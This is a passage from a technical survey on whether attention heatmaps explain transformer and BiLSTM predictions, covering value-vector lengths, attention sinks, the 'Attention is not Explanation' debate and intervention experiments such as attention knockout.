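where f(xⱼ) is the value vector at position j after the head's final matrix has converted it to the size of a hidden state. What token j adds is the product αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and its length is the weight times the length of f(xⱼ). A weight of 0.50 on a vector of length 0.2 adds a vector of length 0.10. A weight of 0.10 on a vector of length 3 adds three times as much.

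In BERT, the tokens that receive the largest attention weights tend to have short vectors, which offset those weights. BERT inserts a separator marker after each stretch of text, and many heads give it very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger a separator's weight, the shorter its vector usually was, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was weaker for the start marker (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25). When they multiplied each weight by the vector's length, all of these tokens contributed little.

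For ordinary words, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was only −0.06, so vector length doesn't systematically offset the weights. Vector lengths within a head typically differed from their average by about 22%, so a word with twice the weight of another will usually add the longer weighted vector too. In this respect, the weights are a fair rough guide to ordinary words. However, rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are shorter, which an attention heatmap doesn't show.

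### Direction, and the missing minus sign

A vector's length still leaves out its direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a single vector can lower the score of the word it came from. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raises or lowers a score.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies an attention head in GPT-2 Small that mostly lowers the scores of tokens it attends to. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers lean towards repeating "love". The head then puts a large weight on "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". In 78% of cases in ordinary web text where the head gave a token a large weight, that token was among the ten whose scores it lowered most. A heatmap of this head would colour "love" darkly, and most people would take the colour to mean that "love" made the prediction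 more likely.

Heads that attend to the same name can also have opposite effects, with one raising the name's score and another lowering it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models through training on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early on, the models preferred "John", partly because a set of heads copied the repeated name. The 160-million-parameter version chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. To show the copying, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only these heads' value vectors at the first "John" with vectors from a version of the sentence that had "Mary" there. The heads then raised the score of "Mary" instead, although the experiment had not directly changed their attention weights. Later in training, another head began to attend to the repeated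 name and lower its score, and the model's answers improved.

### Different weights, same output

In long texts, different attention weights may lead a head to produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the one-number value vectors 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give a sum of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token is darkest in the first heatmap and palest in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number in both cases.

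Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output whenever a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries, because there are then more weights to choose than equations to restrict them. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so the threshold is 66 tokens, a short paragraph. The queries and keys still fix one set of weights for each text, but part of the pattern in a heatmap may have no effect on anything downstream. When Brunner and colleagues removed that part, the peak at BERT's separator in the middle layers disappeared.

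### Each position already contains other words

The labels on a heatmap are also slightly misleading. They name individual words, but above the first layer, the head combines hidden states in which attention has already mixed information from other words.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of each word remains at its own position in BERT. They took the gradient of a hidden state with respect to every input embedding and computed each word's share of the total gradient length. A word's median share of its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% at the end. In the last two layers, another word had the largest share at 30% of positions.

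These figures measure sensitivity and don't mean that the word is nearly gone. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so 10.7% is about six times an equal share. A simple learned conversion could recover the original word from the final hidden state 93% of the time. A dark "film" in layer 10 usually marks a position that the model could identify as "film". But a head may take information about "dull" from that position, and the heatmap can't show this.

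Induction heads depend on this mixing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. At the second B, the induction head attends to C. It can find C only because a head in an earlier layer has written "the previous token was B" into C's hidden state. The heatmap highlights C but not the first B, even though the match depended on that B.

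### The parts of a layer without attention weights

In simplified form, leaving out a rescaling step, a transformer layer does two additions at each position:

h′ = h + (the sum of all the heads' outputs)

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

The first line adds the heads' combined output to the old vector h. The direct route that h takes is called the residual path, and it has no attention weight. Clark and colleagues found that most BERT heads give little weight to the current token. The word's own vector still passes through on the residual path, but a reader who sees only the heatmap might conclude that the model is replacing each word with its neighbours. If the heads' combined output is tiny relative to h, the heads change h very little, however strong the pattern in the heatmap.

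FFN in the second line is the feed-forward network, a pair of learned matrices with a non-linear step between them. It processes each position separately and has no attention weights either. It can strengthen, reverse or discard the information that attention has just brought to a position.

Several experiments suggest that feed-forward blocks, which attention weights leave out, have a large effect on a model's output. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) switched off attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn while a model changed the grammatical form of sentences. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it examined. In the smallest, disabling the top induction head changed a score for copying from context by 1.41, while disabling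 the feed-forward block in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The split depends on the task and on how one disables a component. Kumon and Yanaka describe a process that fits both results, in which feed-forward blocks work out a word's grammatical role, attention moves that information along the sentence, and later blocks turn it into a prediction.

### No particular output

Each row of attention weights belongs to a position in the text, not to an output, so a classifier's "positive" and "negative" scores usually share one row. In a translation model, it can even be unclear which word a row corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues show a German–English model that has just written "a" and is about to write "student". At that position, earlier layers attend to "ein", which matches "a", and later layers attend to "Schüler", which matches "student".

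Attention weights can show which kind of input matters without showing which specific inputs matter most. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a model that reads a numbered series of coefficients, where several heads concentrate on the prime-numbered positions. It used activation patching to measure how much each position affected the output. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention, but position 13 ranked second in effect and position 11 was not in the top ten. Position 31 had the largest effect, although its weight was below 0.01 in the head the paper lists.

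### Weight, contribution and removal

Readers tend to confuse a word's attention weight with its contribution to the output. Suppose a classifier has a single attention head, and its "negative" score is the head's weighted sum. For "The film was dull", the weights are 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.25. Before weighting, the words' value vectors would add 0.05, −0.2, 0.4 and 3.2 to the score. Each word's contribution is its weight times that amount, and the four contributions add up to 0.83.

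After removing a word, we rescale the other weights so that they again add up to 1. Without "dull", the remaining contributions (0.03, −0.02 and 0.02) sum to 0.03 and the remaining weights sum to 0.75, so the new score is 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04. Without "The", the new score is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2.00.

| Word | Weight | Push | Contribution | Score without the word | Drop in score on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
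| The | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2.00 | −1.17 |
| film | 0.10 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| was | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| dull | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

"The" gets the most attention, but "dull" contributes the most by a wide margin. Deleting "dull" almost eliminates the score, as one would hope, but deleting "The" changes the score even more, in the opposite direction. A leave-one-out measure that ignores direction, like the one Jain and Wallace used, would therefore rank "The" first.

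The reason is that the weights have to add up to 1. "The" takes 60% of them and contributes almost nothing, so it dilutes everything else. When it goes, the weight of "dull" rises from 0.25 to 0.625. In general, if a word has weight α and push u, and the full score is S, removing it lowers the score by

α(u − S) / (1 − α)

Removing a word lowers the score only if its push is greater than S, the weighted average push of all the words. Removing "was" slightly raises the score, even though its contribution is positive (0.02), because its push of 0.4 is below the average of 0.83. If the word's value vector were set to zero and the weights left unchanged, the drop in score would equal its contribution exactly.

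These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The weight shows where the head drew information from, the contribution shows how the score of 0.83 came about, and removal shows what the score would have been for a different sentence. Someone asking why the classifier called the review negative probably wants the contribution, while removal is more useful for learning how to change the result. For a "positive" score, the weights would be the same, but every push could differ, and so could the values in the other columns.

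The example also makes attention weights look more reliable as explanations than they would be in a real model, because it assumes that deleting a word doesn't change the other words' value vectors or pre-softmax scores. In a transformer, the vector at "dull" already contains information from "The film was", so removing any of those words would change that vector.

### Attention sinks

"The" behaves like an attention sink in this example, and real models have far more extreme sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and report that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In BERT, the sinks are mostly the markers. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, which would have received about 1/64 if attention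 had been spread evenly over the texts.

The usual explanation is that a head's softmax weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. A head that links objects to verbs has no link to make at an adverb, but it still has to put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token with a very short value vector, its output is close to zero and the hidden state passes through nearly unchanged. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's separators work this way. They found that in the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. They also used gradients to show that changing the attention to separators barely affected the model's predictions. The short value vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found for separators explain why attention to them adds so little to the head's output.

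Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved this explanation for a simple task. A model reads a start marker followed by random vectors, one of which is a trigger. At the trigger it must output the average of the vectors so far, and everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer model put substantial weight on an ordinary vector where the output should be zero, it would have to shrink that vector to almost nothing. It would then lack the information it needs to output the average at the trigger. The model must therefore put nearly all the weight on the start marker, which has no content to lose. Models with several layers need such a sink in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also showed that attention can solve the task without any sink if a ReLU replaces the softmax, because ReLU attention weights can all be zero.

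Ran-Milo cites real heads that do something similar. One in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. Another in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code and mostly idle on Wikipedia text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that idling is useful because it prevents over-mixing. If every head blended in other positions at every layer, the hidden states would become harder to tell apart.

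A sink's weight may not depend on the word that receives it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the weight that tokens in the second half of a 40-token text gave to the first token. Averaged over the heads in layers 4 to 11, it was 0.563. Erasing the first token's embedding left it at 0.561, but giving that token the second token's position code reduced it to 0.017. So in GPT-2, a text's first word will be dark in most heatmaps, whatever the word is. Models that lack some of the components behind GPT-2's sink also have sinks, so the mechanism must differ between designs.

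Removing an attention sink can still damage a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how the term arose when researchers tried to save memory by discarding the oldest part of a long text. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens were gone, and keeping four of them fixed the problem. This is like removing "The", but on a larger scale. The token contributes little, but without it the softmax has to spread its weight over the other tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that a model trained with a dedicated sink token needed only that one.

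Softmax may not be the only cause of attention sinks. Ran-Milo notes that earlier work found no sinks in Mamba, a type of model that replaces softmax attention with a running memory. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) has since reported one. It reconstructs attention-like weights from Mamba's internal calculations and finds that the first token receives the largest share, increasingly so in deeper layers. The two papers don't strictly conflict, because Ran-Milo proved only that softmax forces a sink on one kind of task, not that other designs must avoid sinks. But if the finding holds up with other ways of reconstructing the weights, removing softmax would not guarantee a cleaner heatmap.

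Researchers also disagree about whether sinks are always idle. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast, adding much the same substantial vector to many positions. Both kinds appear as a bright column in an attention map. They found both in DINOv2, an image transformer. Many sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length. Setting the short vectors to zero barely changed the final representation of the image, but removing the broadcasting sinks' contribution did change it.

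It is uncertain how far this applies to text. Clark and colleagues considered whether BERT's separators might collect information about a whole passage, but doubted it because the separators attended almost entirely to themselves and each other. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it could send later tokens a fixed signal but not a summary of the text. A sink later in the text, such as a full stop, can collect information from the tokens before it, and finding out what it does requires examining its value vector.

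## Do attention weights identify the words that decided a prediction?

In 2019, researchers began to test directly whether attention weights identify the words that decided a prediction. In text classifiers built on recurrent networks, the weights agreed only loosely with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights often led to the same prediction. Other researchers objected that some of the tests were unfair to attention, and they were partly right. In later experiments on transformers, interfering with attention could change the output a lot. Attention is therefore important to the model, but the darkest word in a heatmap did not necessarily decide the prediction.

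### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly match two other measures of word importance, gradients and leave-one-out scores, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTM models with a single attention layer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a text, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

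Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings of the same words are. Ignoring ties, it is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A τ of 0.40 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order and 30% are in opposite orders.

The table shows the average τ between attention weights and the other measures for five groups of texts. The averaging model replaces the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, so a word's hidden state contains no information about the words around it.

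| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, baseball rather than hockey | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Simple stories, questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| CNN news articles with questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (IMDb), negative | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries, no diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

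The first and last rows are the extremes for the BiLSTM, and the averaging model did better on every dataset. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM was the problem because it can mix every word of the text into each hidden state.

"Attention is not Explanation" calculated gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which misses any effect a word has by changing the weights. Its leave-one-out test recomputed the weights after removing each word, and the results still agreed poorly with the attention weights, so fixing the weights can't be the main reason for the low agreement.

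Noise is a more serious worry, because most words in a long text hardly matter and their order in any ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace pointed out that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet those two agreed better than attention and leave-one-out did, by more than 0.2 on average, with natural language inference as the only exception. Jain and Wallace allowed that attention might agree with the other measures about the top few words, which are the ones people notice in a heatmap.

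We also can't tell from low agreement which measure is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports an objection by Neely and colleagues that such comparisons assume one of the methods is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of methods for scoring words. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as the truth, and they admitted that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

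### Different weights, same prediction

The second expectation can be tested without comparing attention to another measure. Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states of a text once, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For the negative film review in which "waste" had the most attention, the median change was 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference in many other texts where one word had a very large weight.

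Suppose a text has four hidden states which, on their own, would give "negative" scores of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2. Attention takes a weighted average of these states, so the resulting score must lie between 2.9 and 3.2 whatever the weights are. A BiLSTM can easily produce hidden states like these because it mixes information across positions. One word may then be much darker than the others in the heatmap even though any of the four positions would have produced nearly the same answer.

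For each text, Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights that differed by nearly the maximum. In the film review, the new weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. They concluded that it is misleading to present "waste" as the reason for the prediction, because weights that emphasize "was" produce the same output.

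The 0.01 limit on changes in the output is looser when the model is already confident. If the output is 0.01, the score behind it can fall by any amount and the output will still change by at most 0.01. At an output of 0.50, the score can change by only about 0.04 before the output reaches the limit. Some of the freedom found in the search therefore comes from the model's confidence.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, and very different weights that preserved it were hard to find. Jain and Wallace thought a few highly reliable words determine these predictions. If so, attention works best as an explanation when the evidence is concentrated in a few words, which a keyword search might also find.

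### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer. This is an easier test because it leaves aside which words a hidden state represents. Their models sorted Yahoo questions by topic or predicted review ratings. Some weighted individual words, and others used Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, in which the final attention layer weights whole sentences.

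Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In the hierarchical model for Yahoo questions, 8.7% of texts changed class when the largest weight was removed but not when the random one was, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. The largest weight is therefore a better guide than chance. But neither removal changed the class in 89.6% of texts, or in 84.2% to 87.7% of texts on the three review datasets. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to weigh.

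Redundancy explains part of it. If three sentences of a question are obviously about sport, removing one leaves two. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items until the class changed, and compared four orders of removal:

- random order
- attention weight, largest first
- gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

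If attention picked out the decisive items, removing items in any other order should not change the predicted class much sooner than removing them in order of attention. But in all 16 models that had an encoder (a network that mixes in neighbouring words before the attention layer), the gradient order was faster than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as it was slower. In ten of these models, it was faster for more than half of the test texts.

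The gradient order has an advantage because it is calculated for the predicted class, so the items that support that class come first. An attention weight can be large because a word counts against the class, and removing such a word strengthens the prediction. Serrano and Smith listed among their limitations that large weights might mark items that push towards any class. Still, people usually see a heatmap next to one predicted label and take the dark words as reasons for that label, so the test fits how they use it.

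The results depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer. Models with recurrent encoders often kept their prediction until a very large part of the text was removed. The prediction changed much sooner in models whose encoder combined each word with only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder. In models with no encoder, attention weights ranked the items by importance about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

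### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that attention weights depend on the rest of the model, because the component that computes them is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component by inserting weights by hand, and they searched for new weights separately for each text. They never produced a model that would itself have computed weights favoring "was". The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 words to one number, so it is hardly surprising that other combinations of weights give the same result.

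Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. If a review calls a film "dull" and "boring", pointing to "dull" is incomplete but not false. This argument is convincing when the alternatives are sensible in themselves, but less convincing for "was", which can support a negative verdict only because its hidden state contains information from other words. In their revised paper, Jain and Wallace conceded that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention component, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

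Wiegreffe and Pinter then proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the two-class datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the model needs attention at all. They trained a version that gives every word the same weight and compared F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On AG News, F1 was 0.960 with uniform weights and 0.964 with learned ones, and on the baseball and hockey posts it was 0.934 and 0.942. They dropped both datasets, writing, "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it." This excluded the baseball and hockey posts, on which Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations. On Diabetes, uniform weights lowered F1 much more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

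The second test measures how much attention weights vary through retraining alone, by training the same model eight times from different random starting points. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable, so very different weights would be unusual there. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, ordinary retraining already produced very different weights, which makes the results of the search less impressive. This also weakens the case for using the heatmaps as explanations, because a hospital that retrained its model on the same records could get new explanations for the same patients.

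For the third test, they built a simple network that looks at each word separately and cannot see its neighbours, and they gave it weights from elsewhere. If the BiLSTM's attention weights mark useful words, they should help this network too. The fourth test trains an adversary, a complete second model whose goal is to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. It minimises

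difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how strongly the training favours different weights. The table combines the results, all as F1 scores.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
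| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on all four datasets with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary and tend to fall on words that are informative about the label. But it shows only that the weights are useful to a different model, not which words the BiLSTM used. The BiLSTM may have used the same words, or information that had spread to other positions.

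The adversary results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. On IMDb, with λ at 0.001, the adversary reached an F1 of 0.905 while its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. A complete model computed these alternative weights by itself, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had said was missing. They stressed that the adversary had less freedom than the search run separately on each text. On the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", that search put all the weight on one word, whereas the adversary had to leave weights above 0.1 on several words.

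When they gave the adversary's weights to the simple network, its F1 on IMDb dropped to 0.700. Anemia was an exception, which they attributed to the dataset's many positive cases and to the adversary's weights having stayed closer to the originals. The IMDb adversary's weights were therefore a poor guide to useful words, even though the adversary classified reviews as accurately as the original model. Normal training seems to put attention on informative words but doesn't guarantee this, and a model's accuracy doesn't show whether it has happened.

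Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative weights exist for some tasks and that their own results partly support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They said this should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful account of how a model links inputs to outputs. In their view, whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one. The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Neither paper found that the most attended words were reliably the ones that produced the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that earlier work had left this question largely unanswered.

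### Tasks that need attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought the dispute relied too much on text classification. They compared classification with tasks in which the model relates two texts or writes a translation. They trained one version of each model with uniform attention weights from the start. They trained two others normally, then made the weights uniform in one and shuffled them in the other. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for the translation scores, which are BLEU.

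| Task | Normal | Trained with uniform weights | Uniform weights imposed later | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The Yelp and IMDb rows qualify the first of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests by suggesting that a model may use attention even when the task doesn't require it. A model trained without attention does almost as well as one trained with it, but a model that has learned to use attention loses about six percentage points when its attention weights are made uniform.

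Part of the collapse on the other tasks follows from how the models work, so it is weaker evidence for attention than it looks. In the inference model that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the second sentence affects the prediction only through the attention weights on the first. With uniform weights, the classifier receives no information about the second sentence and does no better than guessing among the three labels. This proves that the weights carry essential information, but it doesn't show whether the word with the largest weight was the decisive one.

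Vashishth and colleagues tested that separately. They removed the largest weight and a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done, and found that removing the largest made much more difference in translation and two-text tasks than in classification. This seems to contradict Jain and Wallace, who found some of their lowest correlations in question answering. Both results can be right if the largest attention weight falls on the most important word in a question-answering text but the other weights rank the remaining words poorly. A user could then rely on the darkest word in a heatmap but not on comparisons among the medium shades.

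One proposed explanation for the difference between tasks is that attention over a single text acts as a gate, a component that scales each hidden state up or down, while in a two-text task the weights also depend on the other text. The distinction is real, but it does little to settle whether attention weights identify the words that decided a prediction, since we could also learn from a gate's settings which hidden states got through.

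The check with human annotators is more informative. Annotators saw the three words with the largest weights and judged whether they were relevant to the prediction. They approved 84% of the original sets for IMDb reviews and 98.5% for simple stories with questions. After the weights were shuffled, the annotators rejected most of the sets in both tasks. The review classifier was still right 84% of the time with shuffled weights, but the question-answering model was right only 24% of the time. The original weights therefore looked convincing in both tasks, although only the question-answering model's predictions depended heavily on them.

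The largest attention weights can also fall on words that suggest opposite labels. In the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video.", they went to "great", "too" and "bad".

### The causal objection

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, questioned whether experiments of this kind can establish causes. They start from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which X explains Y if changing X would change Y. Testing this requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes X while the other causes of Y stay the same.

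Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can use attention weights to identify the words that decided a prediction. The weights depend on the earlier layers, which also supply the hidden states that the weights multiply, so an experimenter who changes only the weights is studying one piece of a larger system. They agree with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation, but for a broader reason, which they think also rules out causal explanations of deep language models in general. They also point out that strange weights that produce the right answer may reflect a real cause, so a counterintuitive explanation can still be true.

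Their conclusion goes too far. In a classifier with one attention layer, a researcher can change only the weights and keep every hidden state exactly as it was, as Jain and Wallace did when they shuffled the weights. Few experiments outside a computer allow such control. Interventions also normally break the link between a variable and its usual causes. In a drug trial, for example, the experimenters decide who takes the drug so that the patients' own reasons for taking it can't affect the result. The shuffling experiment doesn't show how the model would behave on a text for which it computed those weights itself, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to fill that gap with their trained adversary.

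Attention weights have to add up to 1, so an experiment that changes one weight must either change others or break that sum. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because otherwise the sum would be smaller than any the model was trained with. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which studies what determines whether language models recall a fact or copy a statement from the prompt, instead multiplies a single weight in a chosen head by a constant. This leaves the other weights unchanged, but they no longer add up to 1 with the edited one. Either choice can affect the result, so a paper that reports such an experiment should specify which it used.

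Grimsley and colleagues recommend other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical ones, which explain a system's behaviour by its structure instead of tracing causes through it. They also warn about explanations that offer only a feeling of understanding. If a rejected applicant changes the words that a heatmap highlighted and the decision stays the same, the applicant has wasted time by relying on the explanation. This practical point holds even if one rejects their argument about surgery.

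### From classifiers to transformers

Most of these results come from models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network. A transformer has attention in every layer, so changing the weights also alters the hidden states that later layers receive. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in more and more layers of BERT, its performance fell substantially, even on single-text classification. Jain and Wallace's finding that shuffling hardly matters therefore does not hold for BERT. But shuffling is a crude test in a transformer, because it also scrambles the heads that link each word to its neighbours or to special markers, and this may disrupt almost any computation in later layers.

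In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) made a gentler change. For every head in BERT and two similar models, they averaged the attention weights over many texts and used these averages for every new text. A head could still attend mostly to the previous word or the start marker, but its weights no longer depended on which words were in the text. The researchers froze each version of the model and trained a new classifier on top of it.

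Performance fell by only 8% on average. One of the models, RoBERTa-base, still classified 87% of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 91% with its normal weights. An attention heatmap of the altered model would look the same for a positive and a negative review of the same length, so it could not identify the words that decided the classification. The loss was larger when the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, with the score falling from 0.47 to 0.31. Better models also lost more, so today's far stronger models may lose more than these did.

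About half of the attention heads could have constant weights with little or no loss in performance. A head chosen at random for a heatmap may well be one whose text-specific weights hardly matter to the task. However, the new classifiers could adapt to the altered model, so the experiment measures how much useful information remained, not how an existing classifier's predictions would have changed.

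### Blocking attention in models that generate text

Research on chatbot-style models has moved from comparing weights to interfering with them. Kadem and Zheng review this change in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) and argue that looking at attention can suggest hypotheses that only intervention can confirm. Most of the studies they review switch off whole heads. This removes the weights and the value vectors together, so it can show that a head matters without showing that its most attended word does. Kadem and Zheng also warn that redundant heads can look unimportant when researchers switch them off one at a time, as redundant words can in a leave-one-out test.

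Attention knockout is more specific, because it blocks the path between chosen positions. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model predicts the next word from the last position, so information about France must reach that position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) set the attention weights from the last position to the subject to zero, over several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J). In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Information about the relation, such as "capital of", reached the last position before information about the subject. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with English and non-English prompts and found that blocking either kind of information harmed predictions most in layers 10 to 20.

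These experiments answer this section's question better than a heatmap does, because they identify words whose information the model needed. But they remove weights regardless of size. A path can matter even though each weight along it is small. A head can also give "France" a large weight in a layer where blocking it makes no difference, and a heatmap of that layer would not show that the weight was unnecessary.

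Some researchers now use the intervention itself as an explanation method. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores the earlier steps of a model's written reasoning by interfering with attention to them. To check the scores on school maths problems, it removes the highest-ranked steps and measures how much less probable a later step becomes. The main results are for whichever layer worked best, so choosing a layer remains a problem even for a method that intervenes.

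Changing where a model attends, without switching attention off, can also alter its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made attention uniform in every head of 180 small transformers. This pushed models towards either a hierarchical or a linear rule on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which kinds of heads they had. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. The models had lost some correct answers when the researchers removed an intermediate reasoning step. The researchers then redirected attention among the parts of the image while keeping the total attention to the image constant. This recovered some of the lost answers, so the placement of attention was a real cause of them, but even "oracle" attention, the best case in the experiment, recovered only 49% to 60%.

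### Redistributing attention in GPT-2, LLaMA and OPT

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether moving attention to certain words would help language models use earlier text. They chose function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which might act as anchors for the words around them. They added a constant δ to every function token's attention score before the softmax, in every head and layer. Their largest setting, δ = 2, multiplies a function token's weight relative to any non-function token's by e², or about 7.4. The actual increase was smaller because the weights must add up to 1. Average attention to function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

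Dangal and Shakya report no significant benefit in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, and the gains and losses cancelled out overall. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points at δ = 0.1, the weakest setting above zero, but that result comes from only two runs. They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it, and that function tokens help through the information in their hidden states.

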